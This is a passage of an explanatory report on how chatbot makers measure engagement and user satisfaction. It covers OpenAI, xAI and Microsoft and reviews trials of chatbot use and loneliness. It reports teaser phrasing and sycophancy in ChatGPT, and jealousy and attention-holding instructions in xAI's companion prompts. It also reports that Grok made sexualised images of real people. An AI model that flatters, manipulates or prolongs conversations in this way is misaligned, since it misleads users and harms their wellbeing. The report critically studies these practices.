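That is a lot to ask of changes to the model alone. Of the eight versions of Meta's characters tested after their public launch, only one raised breadth, a similar measure, by more than 5%. But ChatGPT was still attracting new users, which also raises the daily count:

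daily users = weekly users × average days active per week ÷ 7

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that they used it on an average of three days a week, which gives 343 million daily users. OpenAI could then meet the goal without longer sessions, either by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits or by getting existing users to open ChatGPT on one extra day about every seven weeks.

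By mid-October Altman had announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more of a friend again. Users can now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Gizmodo noted that OpenAI announced this loosening, along with erotica for verified adults, around the time of the Code Orange. The timing suggests OpenAI wanted to win users back, but it doesn't show that the daily-user goal caused the change, because users had been asking for a warmer chatbot since August.

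### The code red memo and LM Arena

In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Goldman (2025) links this to the success of Google's Gemini 3 and to growing competition from Anthropic and Meta. Altman told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Tangermann adds in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that advertising and a personal assistant were also to be delayed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before to focus everyone on a single goal.

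Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explain that these signals include users' one-click feedback, as opposed to evaluations by professionals, and that OpenAI had used this feedback to train GPT-4o. They report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the rise in engagement it had produced. "Better use" could mean giving the signals more weight or filtering out ratings that reward flattery.

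He also wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. These choices determine each model's score.

The votes are explicit feedback, like the choices between paired replies that OpenAI collects inside ChatGPT, and flattery can sway them too. When the leading models are about equally good, even a slight preference for flattery could decide which ranks first.

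Unlike OpenAI's other targets, LM Arena has public results. A voter also judges a single pair of replies and may never use either model again, so a high rank shows that a model makes a good first impression, but not whether people return to it or benefit from it over time.

OpenAI was fairly open about wanting more users. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) quotes a public thread in which Turley wrote that the company's focus was to make ChatGPT more capable, "continue growing" and make it feel "even more intuitive and personal". The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of products, described a different aim for 2026, which was to close the gap between what AI can do and how people use it. That aim is closer to task completion, but nobody has reported a numerical target for it.

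### The missed billion and departing subscribers

OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Early in 2026 ChatGPT had 910 million, according to The Information, which reports that growth began to slow when GPT-5 launched. Users had complained that the new model's personality was colder and that its abilities had improved less than they expected. The total was still about 14% higher than the 800 million reported in the autumn, so OpenAI may well have met its daily-user goal even though it missed the weekly one.

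OpenAI wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its daily and weekly users "continue to produce all-time highs", but a record number of users can still fall short of a target.

OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up again in 2026 thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and did better at workplace tasks. They evidently believed that the chatbot's tone affects how many people use it. The effect itself is less clear, because the updates changed tone and ability together, and the leaders had a reason to give investors an encouraging account. They also expected 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about a third of the world's population, which would require growth of roughly 25% a year.

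In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets and was still struggling with its rate of subscriber losses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). OpenAI dismissed the report as "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. In July, internal figures showed ChatGPT approaching a billion weekly users, about seven months after the target date, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

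In its August statement, OpenAI predicted that people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for the long term. *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), a report from the investment-data firm PitchBook, puts subscriber churn at 41% a year, or about 4.3% a month if people leave at a steady rate. If that figure is right, it would be a disappointing result by OpenAI's own reasoning, although some of those who left may have found ChatGPT useful but preferred a cheaper plan or a competitor.

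### Changes to ChatGPT's manner in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting how ChatGPT replies. The table lists the main changes to tone and speed that it announced between January and May 2026. The "Thinking" models reason longer before replying than the "Instant" models.

| Date | Model | Change | Reason or benefit given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Less reasoning time on two settings | Users preferred faster replies |
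| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational by default | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, key information first | Better style and quality |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends and caveats | User feedback |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers | None |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer very long or bullet-heavy replies | Easier to read, more natural |

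OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January, then more measured and grounded less than three weeks later.

The January change to reasoning time is a clear example of user preference determining a model's behavior. OpenAI made another small reduction in February "based on testing", and said it runs experiments to find the best balance between quality and speed. Users notice a delay immediately, but they may never learn that a slower answer would have been better. Less reasoning also saves OpenAI computing power.

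On 13 February OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, six months after bringing it back for paying users who missed it. This shows that the company was willing to upset some of its most attached users. It probably lost little usage, though, since only 0.1% of users still chose the model every day. Low use may even have been a reason to retire it. When OpenAI announced the retirement of two more models in May, it said it was withdrawing older ones "with limited usage".

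The 16 March update provides the best evidence on whether OpenAI tries to prolong conversations. The company said it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Such phrases hold something back so that the user will send another message. ChatGPT had therefore picked up a habit one would expect from a chatbot trained for engagement, and OpenAI chose to weaken it. By then the company was testing adverts, so extra messages from some users could earn it money. On 5 March it had also promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing less back and forth to give users the result they want.

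OpenAI didn't explain where the teasers came from. Training on ratings could have produced them, because people may rate a reply highly when it offers more. The 3 March update may also have contributed, since it was meant to remove "unnecessary dead ends" that interrupt conversation.

Cutting back on teasers is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't try to maximize messages above all else. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI doesn't care about usage, because people who find teasers irritating may come back more often once there are fewer of them. The most informative figure would be the number of messages per user before and after the update, which OpenAI's announcement didn't include. If that number fell and OpenAI kept the change anyway, the company gave up some usage for a better product.

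### Revenue replaces weekly users

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders couldn't see which measures it had given regulators. The newest known target comes from a memo to staff on 3 December 2026, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the most important metric would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly users. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report on the memo.

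Discounting counts money expected later as worth less than money received now. If R₀ is this year's revenue, R₁ next year's, and so on, and r is the yearly discount rate, then:

time-discounted revenue = R₀ + R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + …

Suppose a change to ChatGPT brings in an extra $60 million this year but loses $90 million next year because users tire of it. At an invented discount rate of 20%, next year's loss counts as $75 million, so the change loses the company $15 million overall. In principle, the metric therefore penalizes a chatbot that wins users quickly but drives them away later. But Brockman also told staff to plan most projects around six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". A team that checked its results after six months would see the gain but not next year's loss.

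Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" because they "require a second step to turn into revenue". A year earlier, OpenAI had described return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Usage can roughly indicate both usefulness and future income, but these two reasons for tracking it lead to different decisions when a change makes money without helping anyone.

The memo followed a disappointing quarter. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription, and OpenAI still plans to attract more weekly users, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same memo. To earn more from the other 1.1 billion, OpenAI has to show them adverts or persuade them to subscribe.

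凤凰网科技 also reports that Brockman wants all employees to consider the effect on revenue before they pursue a project, while resisting any pressure that would obstruct OpenAI's mission. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had described its Model Spec as a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The company can pursue revenue through prices and ads without breaking that commitment, but the commitment will be harder to keep if the people who train the models must weigh revenue before starting a project.

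### Whether the targets contradict the statement

Taken literally, the August statement is consistent with all of these targets. For example, the goal of 5% more daily users is based on a measure that OpenAI had publicly said it watched.

The argument that the targets contradict OpenAI's statement rests on the company's priorities. OpenAI had said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do, yet none of the reported targets measures that. Turley also set the daily-user goal while telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people. This suggests that OpenAI saw weak usage as a problem even when it was partly caused by the chatbot flattering people less. The leaked targets may be unrepresentative, because the Code Orange memo contained other goals, some of which may have concerned quality or safety. Still, the known targets fit the statement's wording much better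 than its order of priorities.

The usage targets reveal less about training, since staff can pursue more daily users through features such as Pulse, without changing the model. Staff can also change the chatbot's tone without further training, as OpenAI did in January when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the system prompt. Altman's request for better use of user signals comes closest to a decision about training, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on such signals, but the company hasn't published how much weight it gave them in any later model.

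## Time spent at xAI and successful sessions at Microsoft

None of OpenAI's known targets concerns time spent, but Elon Musk promoted that measure at xAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer Copilot until March 2026, preferred almost the opposite measure, the share of sessions that went well for the user. Neither company has published its formula.

### From user seconds to user active seconds

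Musk had already used a measure of time at X, his social network. In January 2024 he posted a graph of the total seconds people spent there. The seven-day average was 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours, presumably per day. According to *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024), Musk called this total, counted on Android and iOS phones, the "hardest to game". A source at X explained that user seconds leave out bots, which count as active users for as long as they are logged in.

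The total is a product of two numbers:

total user seconds = active users × average seconds per user

A total of 360.7 billion seconds could come from 200 million people spending half an hour each or 100 million spending an hour, so a network can lose half its users without changing the total if the rest stay twice as long. Robison suspected that X was increasingly left with its most devoted users, which would raise the average time per user. The figure was also hard to compare because no competitor used the same metric and because the seven days fell in the holiday season, when many people had more time for their phones.

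Musk left his US government role in May 2025 and was then constantly at xAI's offices, where he pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin write in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Washington Post, early 2026) that he championed a new metric "in meeting after meeting". The metric, "user active seconds", measured how long people spent talking with the chatbot.

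The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, but only two people told them about this metric. The report doesn't define the metric or give a numerical goal, so it is unclear whether it counts the time someone spends reading a reply or leaves a voice conversation open, and whether staff looked at the total or the average per person.

Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, so the company has neither confirmed nor denied the account. It has publicly reported Grok's monthly users rather than time spent. The share-sale filing by SpaceX, xAI's owner, includes a plan to raise X's revenue by "increasing engagement across our users", according to Social Media Today. That is a little closer to the leaked metric, but the plan is for the social network, and "engagement" may not mean time spent.

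### Companions instructed to hold attention

Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion character. The Post obtained the instructions for Ani and other companions from the source code of Grok's website. Ani was to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Another instruction was to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". If the conversation stalled, a companion was to "toss in a fun question or a random story".

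That last tactic discourages people from ending a conversation, because someone who has run out of things to say gets a new question and has to ignore it to leave. The instructions would probably raise user active seconds, whether or not xAI's staff wrote them for that purpose.

These instructions were part of the system prompt, which makes some replies more likely but doesn't change the model. If xAI deleted the lines about jealousy, Ani would probably be less jealous in the next conversation, whereas a habit learned in training can persist without any instruction. The prompts are strong evidence of how xAI wanted its companions to behave, but they don't show that xAI rewarded long conversations in training. A habit could still pass from a prompt into the model if xAI later trained on the companions' conversations, much as Meta's character models apparently picked up emojis from earlier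 versions. No public evidence shows that this happened at xAI.

Siddiqui and colleagues found evidence of a change in xAI's training, which concerned sexual content rather than time spent. xAI has hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs so that engineers can improve them. The company originally advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had changed that rule, according to two people, and an employee who worked on audio said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. That spring, xAI had asked staff who worked with the tutors to sign a waiver about disturbing content. Some of those staff concluded that the company might now produce whatever would attract and keep users.

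So popularity may well have influenced what xAI trained Grok to do. But nobody has reported that xAI used user active seconds as a training signal or to choose between versions of Grok.

### Grok's rise in downloads

Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than over the same days in December, according to the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. The app also entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store, after ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT for a long time. The Post's reporters write that Musk's push had worked in at least this way.

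The cause is unclear, because in the same weeks a scandal was drawing attention to Grok and Musk was promoting a new model. xAI had built its image-editing tools into X in December, and users were asking Grok to "undress" photographs of real women. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

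The downloads are weak evidence about user active seconds, because a person can download an app, make one picture and never open it again. To learn whether the metric had its intended effect, an outsider would need the average time per user before and after Musk began promoting it, which xAI hasn't released.

### Suleyman's successful session rate

Suleyman described his preferred measure in an April 2025 interview with Dastin (2025), in *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, a Reuters report. His division tracked the usual figures, including daily and weekly users and how intensively people used Copilot. But he said he really focused the team on "SSR, the rate of successful sessions":

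SSR = successful sessions ÷ all sessions judged

Suleyman considered time spent one of the crude "proxies for quality" that companies relied on when consumers gave software less immediate feedback. Microsoft could now learn from anonymised logs of what people typed. It had an AI model assess the sentiment in those logs and help determine how many sessions succeeded.

Suleyman said SSR had gone up "dramatically" in four months and added that "that's what we optimize for", so it was clearly a target. He may also have meant that Microsoft used SSR to train its models or to choose which versions to launch, but he didn't specify. He declined to give the rate, so outsiders can't check the improvement.

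### How a model can judge a session

Microsoft hasn't published the method behind SSR, but its researchers have published one for a very similar job. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, call it SPUR, short for Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics. They tested it on conversations from Bing Copilot, an earlier form of Microsoft's consumer chatbot. SPUR uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in three steps:

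1. The researchers collect conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. GPT-4 reads each one and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons, 100 at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction, and revises the list with every new batch. It makes a second list of ten signs of dissatisfaction in the same way.
3. Given a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present. An absent sign scores 0. A sign that is present scores from 1 to 10, depending on how much it is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction.

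If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the signs of satisfaction and d₁ to d₁₀ those for dissatisfaction, the total is:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀)

The result lies between −100 and 100. Suppose a user thanks the chatbot (7 points), asks a curious follow-up question (5) and complains about an error (4). The session scores 7 + 5 − 4 = 8. To turn scores into a success rate, a company could choose a cut-off, such as zero, and calculate the share of sessions above it.

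Bing Copilot had already had more than 5 billion conversations, so running GPT-4 on all of them would have cost too much. The researchers instead trained small classifiers to reproduce GPT-4's labels for two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on live conversations for a week. Users expressed praise more often through the thumbs and criticism more often in words. This supports Suleyman's case for reading the logs, because a company that counts only thumbs will miss many complaints.

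Lin and colleagues suggest that estimates of satisfaction could help developers run A/B tests and optimize their models. So an automated judge could serve as a launch test or a training signal, although the paper doesn't report that Microsoft used SPUR as either.

### How accurate the judge is

The researchers gave SPUR about 400 Bing Copilot conversations to learn from and tested it on about 40,000 others. Its rating matched the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down 77% of the time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 75.4 out of 100.

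That result is useful but not impressive. GPT-4 matched the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down 74% of the time when the researchers asked it to rate the conversation without a rubric. Two weaker methods matched it about 70% of the time, and their low F1 scores suggest that they did so mostly by giving nearly every conversation the more common label.

An outside test was less favourable. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR on three public collections of task-oriented conversations and added a neutral category for users who were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Eleven of the paper's 12 scores for SPUR are between 32 and 57 out of 100. Microsoft's researchers had reported scores between 59 and 74 on the same collections without a neutral category. The comparison is a little unfair because SPUR wasn't designed to recognise neutral users, but real chatbots have many of them.

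A judge that makes mistakes can still detect improvement. If it were right about 77% of successful sessions and 77% of unsuccessful ones, a true rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% would appear as a rise from about 55% to 61%. Random errors make the change look smaller but don't reverse it. Errors that favour one version of the chatbot are more dangerous because they can make a worse version look better.

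### What counts as satisfaction

Some of the signs that GPT-4 extracted from the Bing Copilot conversations are surprising. The table describes six of the 20.

| Sign | What the user does | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Has a long conversation that covers several topics | Satisfaction |
| Follow-up | Asks for more out of curiosity | Satisfaction |
| Personal details | Shares details about themselves or asks how the chatbot is | Satisfaction |
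| Correction | Politely corrects the chatbot's mistakes | Satisfaction |
| Repetition | Makes the same request several times | Dissatisfaction |
| Sudden end | Leaves before the chatbot has met the request | Dissatisfaction |

SPUR gives points for long conversations and for personal ones. If SSR works like SPUR, a company that optimizes for SSR is also partly optimizing for time spent. A companion like Ani, which keeps people talking about themselves, could score well on the first three signs. The two leaders' measures may therefore be less opposed than they sound. But SPUR distinguishes a long conversation driven by curiosity from one in which the user keeps repeating a request, while user active seconds would count both the same way.

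#### Satisfied but misled

In SPUR's final step, the prompt tells GPT-4 to evaluate the user's messages and use the chatbot's replies only as context. This makes sense for estimating satisfaction, but it means GPT-4 doesn't check whether the answers were right. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, gets a confident but wrong answer, and writes "Thank you, that's such a relief!" The session scores as a success, while a correct answer that disappoints the tenant may score as a failure.

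The 77% accuracy figure doesn't show that the judge is unaffected by sycophancy, because it measures agreement with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and sycophantic answers can earn a thumbs-up too. A satisfaction judge measures task completion only when the user can tell whether the task is complete.

#### Leaving without a word

When a user reads one answer and closes the app, SPUR's signs can indicate either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Expressing no frustration is a sign of satisfaction, and anyone who leaves silently expresses none. But if the request remained unmet, leaving silently counts as a sudden end, a sign of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 therefore has to assess whether the reply was good enough, with little evidence from the user's words.

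The published accuracy figures don't cover this problem well, because the researchers tested SPUR on Bing Copilot conversations that users had rated, and people who leave without a word seldom rate them. According to *CAUSE*, a study of task-oriented systems, other tests of such methods usually rely on conversations that come overwhelmingly from satisfied users, so researchers know less about how well the methods detect dissatisfaction.

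A company could exclude unclear sessions, but then its success rate would describe only the people who react. Suleyman didn't tell Reuters how Microsoft handles those sessions.

#### Easier tasks

A success rate also depends on what people ask for. In this invented example, a company compares 1,000 sessions from January with 1,000 from May, and its judge makes no mistakes.

| | January sessions | January success rate | May sessions | May success rate |
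|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 500 | 90% | 800 | 88% |
| Hard tasks | 500 | 50% | 200 | 46% |
| **All tasks** | **1,000** | **70%** | **1,000** | **79.6%** |

The chatbot got worse at both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall success rate rose by almost ten points because a larger share of sessions were easy. That could happen if an advertising campaign brought in people with simple questions, or if people with hard ones left for a competitor. With January's even split of tasks, the May rate would have been only 67%.

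A randomized A/B test removes most of this problem, because both versions start with the same mix of users. But Suleyman described a change over four months, and he didn't say whether Microsoft had adjusted for the kinds of tasks people brought.

Microsoft's research shows how quickly the mix of tasks can change. Its Semantic Telemetry project uses language models to label anonymous conversations by topic, difficulty, and the user's expertise and satisfaction. It scores satisfaction with a 20-question rubric like SPUR's. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* reports that the share of novices' conversations involving complex tasks rose from about 36% in January 2024 to 67% in August. It also reports that, in a random sample of 45,000 Bing Chat users in May 2024, people with one session a week tended to use the chatbot like a search engine, while those with four or more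 did the most complex work.

A company that raised its success rate by attracting simple questions might therefore neglect the users who return most often. Simple tasks also don't guarantee satisfaction, since novices brought simpler tasks than experts did but were the least satisfied group, no matter how knowledgeable the chatbot seemed.

Reporting the rate separately for easy and hard tasks, or holding the mix of tasks constant, would fix this. Researchers already have the tools to do so. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR's score alongside a label for each task's complexity, and measures engagement separately by the number of words the user typed.

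### Copilot's small audience

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in January 2026 that daily users of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year. The app still had only about 6 million daily users in February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Gemini, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (Law, 2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief from June, estimates that the consumer app's daily users on American phones had fallen by 60% since the start of the year, the largest drop among the chatbots it tracked.

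On 17 March 2026 Microsoft combined its consumer and business Copilot teams. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) linked the change to a rush to improve the assistant and get more people to use it. Jacob Andreou, who had worked on growth at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, took charge of Copilot. Suleyman moved to developing Microsoft's own models, though he wrote to staff that he would keep supporting Andreou on product strategy.

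Andreou has since cut surplus versions of Copilot, according to *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026). In August, Microsoft began merging the consumer and business apps, as *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) describes another reshuffle in October, after which Andreou was still in charge.

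### Whether the metric survived

No public source shows whether Microsoft still uses SSR. Nadella and Suleyman didn't mention it in their memos about the reorganisation, published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Nadella praised Andreou's "growth framework" but didn't say which measures it used. Microsoft never published the rate even when Suleyman was promoting it, so staff may still track it internally.

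Microsoft's more recent figures mostly concern its business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In July 2026 Nadella told investors that its average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". Law points out that he gave no number, and that Microsoft's figures had switched between products and measures within seven months. Microsoft also reported that user satisfaction scores had doubled in three quarters, but Law doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated them. Business customers can see a "satisfaction rate" on their own dashboards, which Microsoft (2025) bases on users' thumbs up and thumbs down rather than a model's judgement of the whole session.

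By October, Nadella was emphasising consumption. The number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). Microsoft now earns more when those customers use Copilot more, whether or not their sessions succeed.

No one can tell whether SSR held Copilot back, because ChatGPT had a long head start and Microsoft changed its products, prices and management too often for anyone to isolate the effect of one metric. SSR also doesn't measure audience size. A chatbot with 80 successes in 100 sessions has the same 80% rate as one with 80 million successes in 100 million sessions. Suleyman's dramatic improvement and Copilot's small audience could therefore both be real.

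## Attempts to measure whether use is good for the user

A successful session rate can show that people left a conversation satisfied, but not whether they were better off a month later. OpenAI's aim of healthy engagement depends on that longer-term effect. Since 2025, researchers inside and outside the companies have tried to measure the effects of use. Some survey people over weeks or months, some use a language model to look for warning signs in real conversations, and others test how chatbots answer difficult prompts. Only the surveys measure users themselves, but the other methods are quicker.

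### A survey and a month-long trial of ChatGPT

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, when its safety researchers worked with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of the researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they began the work without knowing what they would find.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. The "power users" had each been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of its users. In November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 control users answered a short questionnaire.

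Power users were only slightly more likely than the other users surveyed to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, and only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The two groups' conversations differed more. The researchers used a language model to check over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey", and found more of them among power users. The survey can't show how common attachment is among all ChatGPT users, because it covered only voice users who chose to answer a pop-up on the website.

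The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

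The table gives the main results after four weeks, adjusted for each person's starting score. The comparisons of voice and topic are also adjusted for daily time spent using the chatbot.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
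| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These numbers are regression coefficients written as β, which usually means they are in standard deviations. If so, they are small. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average would finish about 0.02 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4, and about 0.07 points more dependent on a scale from 1 to 5.

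The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat beyond a required minimum. Their average use ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't account for what happened during the month. A break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more eager to talk to a chatbot.

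Even the results for voice are weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice increased use. Comparing people who spent the same time, such as six minutes a day, therefore means comparing average voice users with unusually keen text users. A company deciding whether to launch the voice would also want to know its total effect, including any harm from the extra minutes.

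Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI made any of these questionnaires a target or a launch test, though it drew on the research for a later test of emotional reliance. If it set a target for loneliness, staff could meet it by attracting users who were already less lonely, without helping anyone.

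### Taking the chatbot away

A newer trial did assign use at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

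The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break. Participants also met more people in person, and their working hours didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so replacing friends with an AI companion probably doesn't explain the result. Some reported asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

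The result depends on the outcome measured. The break had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or on a broader measure of wellbeing. A company that tracked only those would have concluded that ChatGPT was harmless and missed a small harmful effect on loneliness.

People who had spent more time with AI each day gained no more from the break than lighter users, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more. This is a reason not to treat shorter sessions as proof of healthier use.

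The trial has weaknesses. Everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and those with the longer break could earn $80 for complying, compared with under $6 for the others. The final survey was completed by 74% of the control group and 86% of those who took the longer break, so the remaining groups may have differed, though an analysis that corrected for dropouts gave similar results. The trial also compared using AI assistants with not using them, so it doesn't show whether one version of ChatGPT is better for people than another.

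### When people want what they like less

Other trials have compared versions of a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They adjusted the internal activity of one Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

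In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health, and they didn't find the warmer versions more helpful.

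First-day ratings would exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Retention might not show the decline either, because people can keep coming back to something they enjoy less. That would weaken Turley's argument that users who return after three months must be getting their problems solved.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people, so measuring only social hours would have missed the effect.

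In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that used these preferences to decide which to launch would therefore have chosen the style that lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial.

### Evidence beyond a month

In the longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional and user-made characters, and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. Heavy users spent less time with people in person, which accounted for most of that association.

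The associations were weak, and participants chose how much to use the app, so unhappiness could have led some of them to spend less time with other people and more with their chatbots. People who used the app intensively at the start were also more likely to be using it a year later, so a company that judged itself by retention would count them as successes.

Not all the evidence points to harm. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised trial of an AI programme designed to support students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students who had the programme, with a standardised difference of 0.03. The benefit was tiny, and it came from a purpose-built programme rather than a general chatbot.

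*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were found to be more habit-forming than the companion. So a habit of returning is not specific to companionship, and it may be harmless.

### OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment

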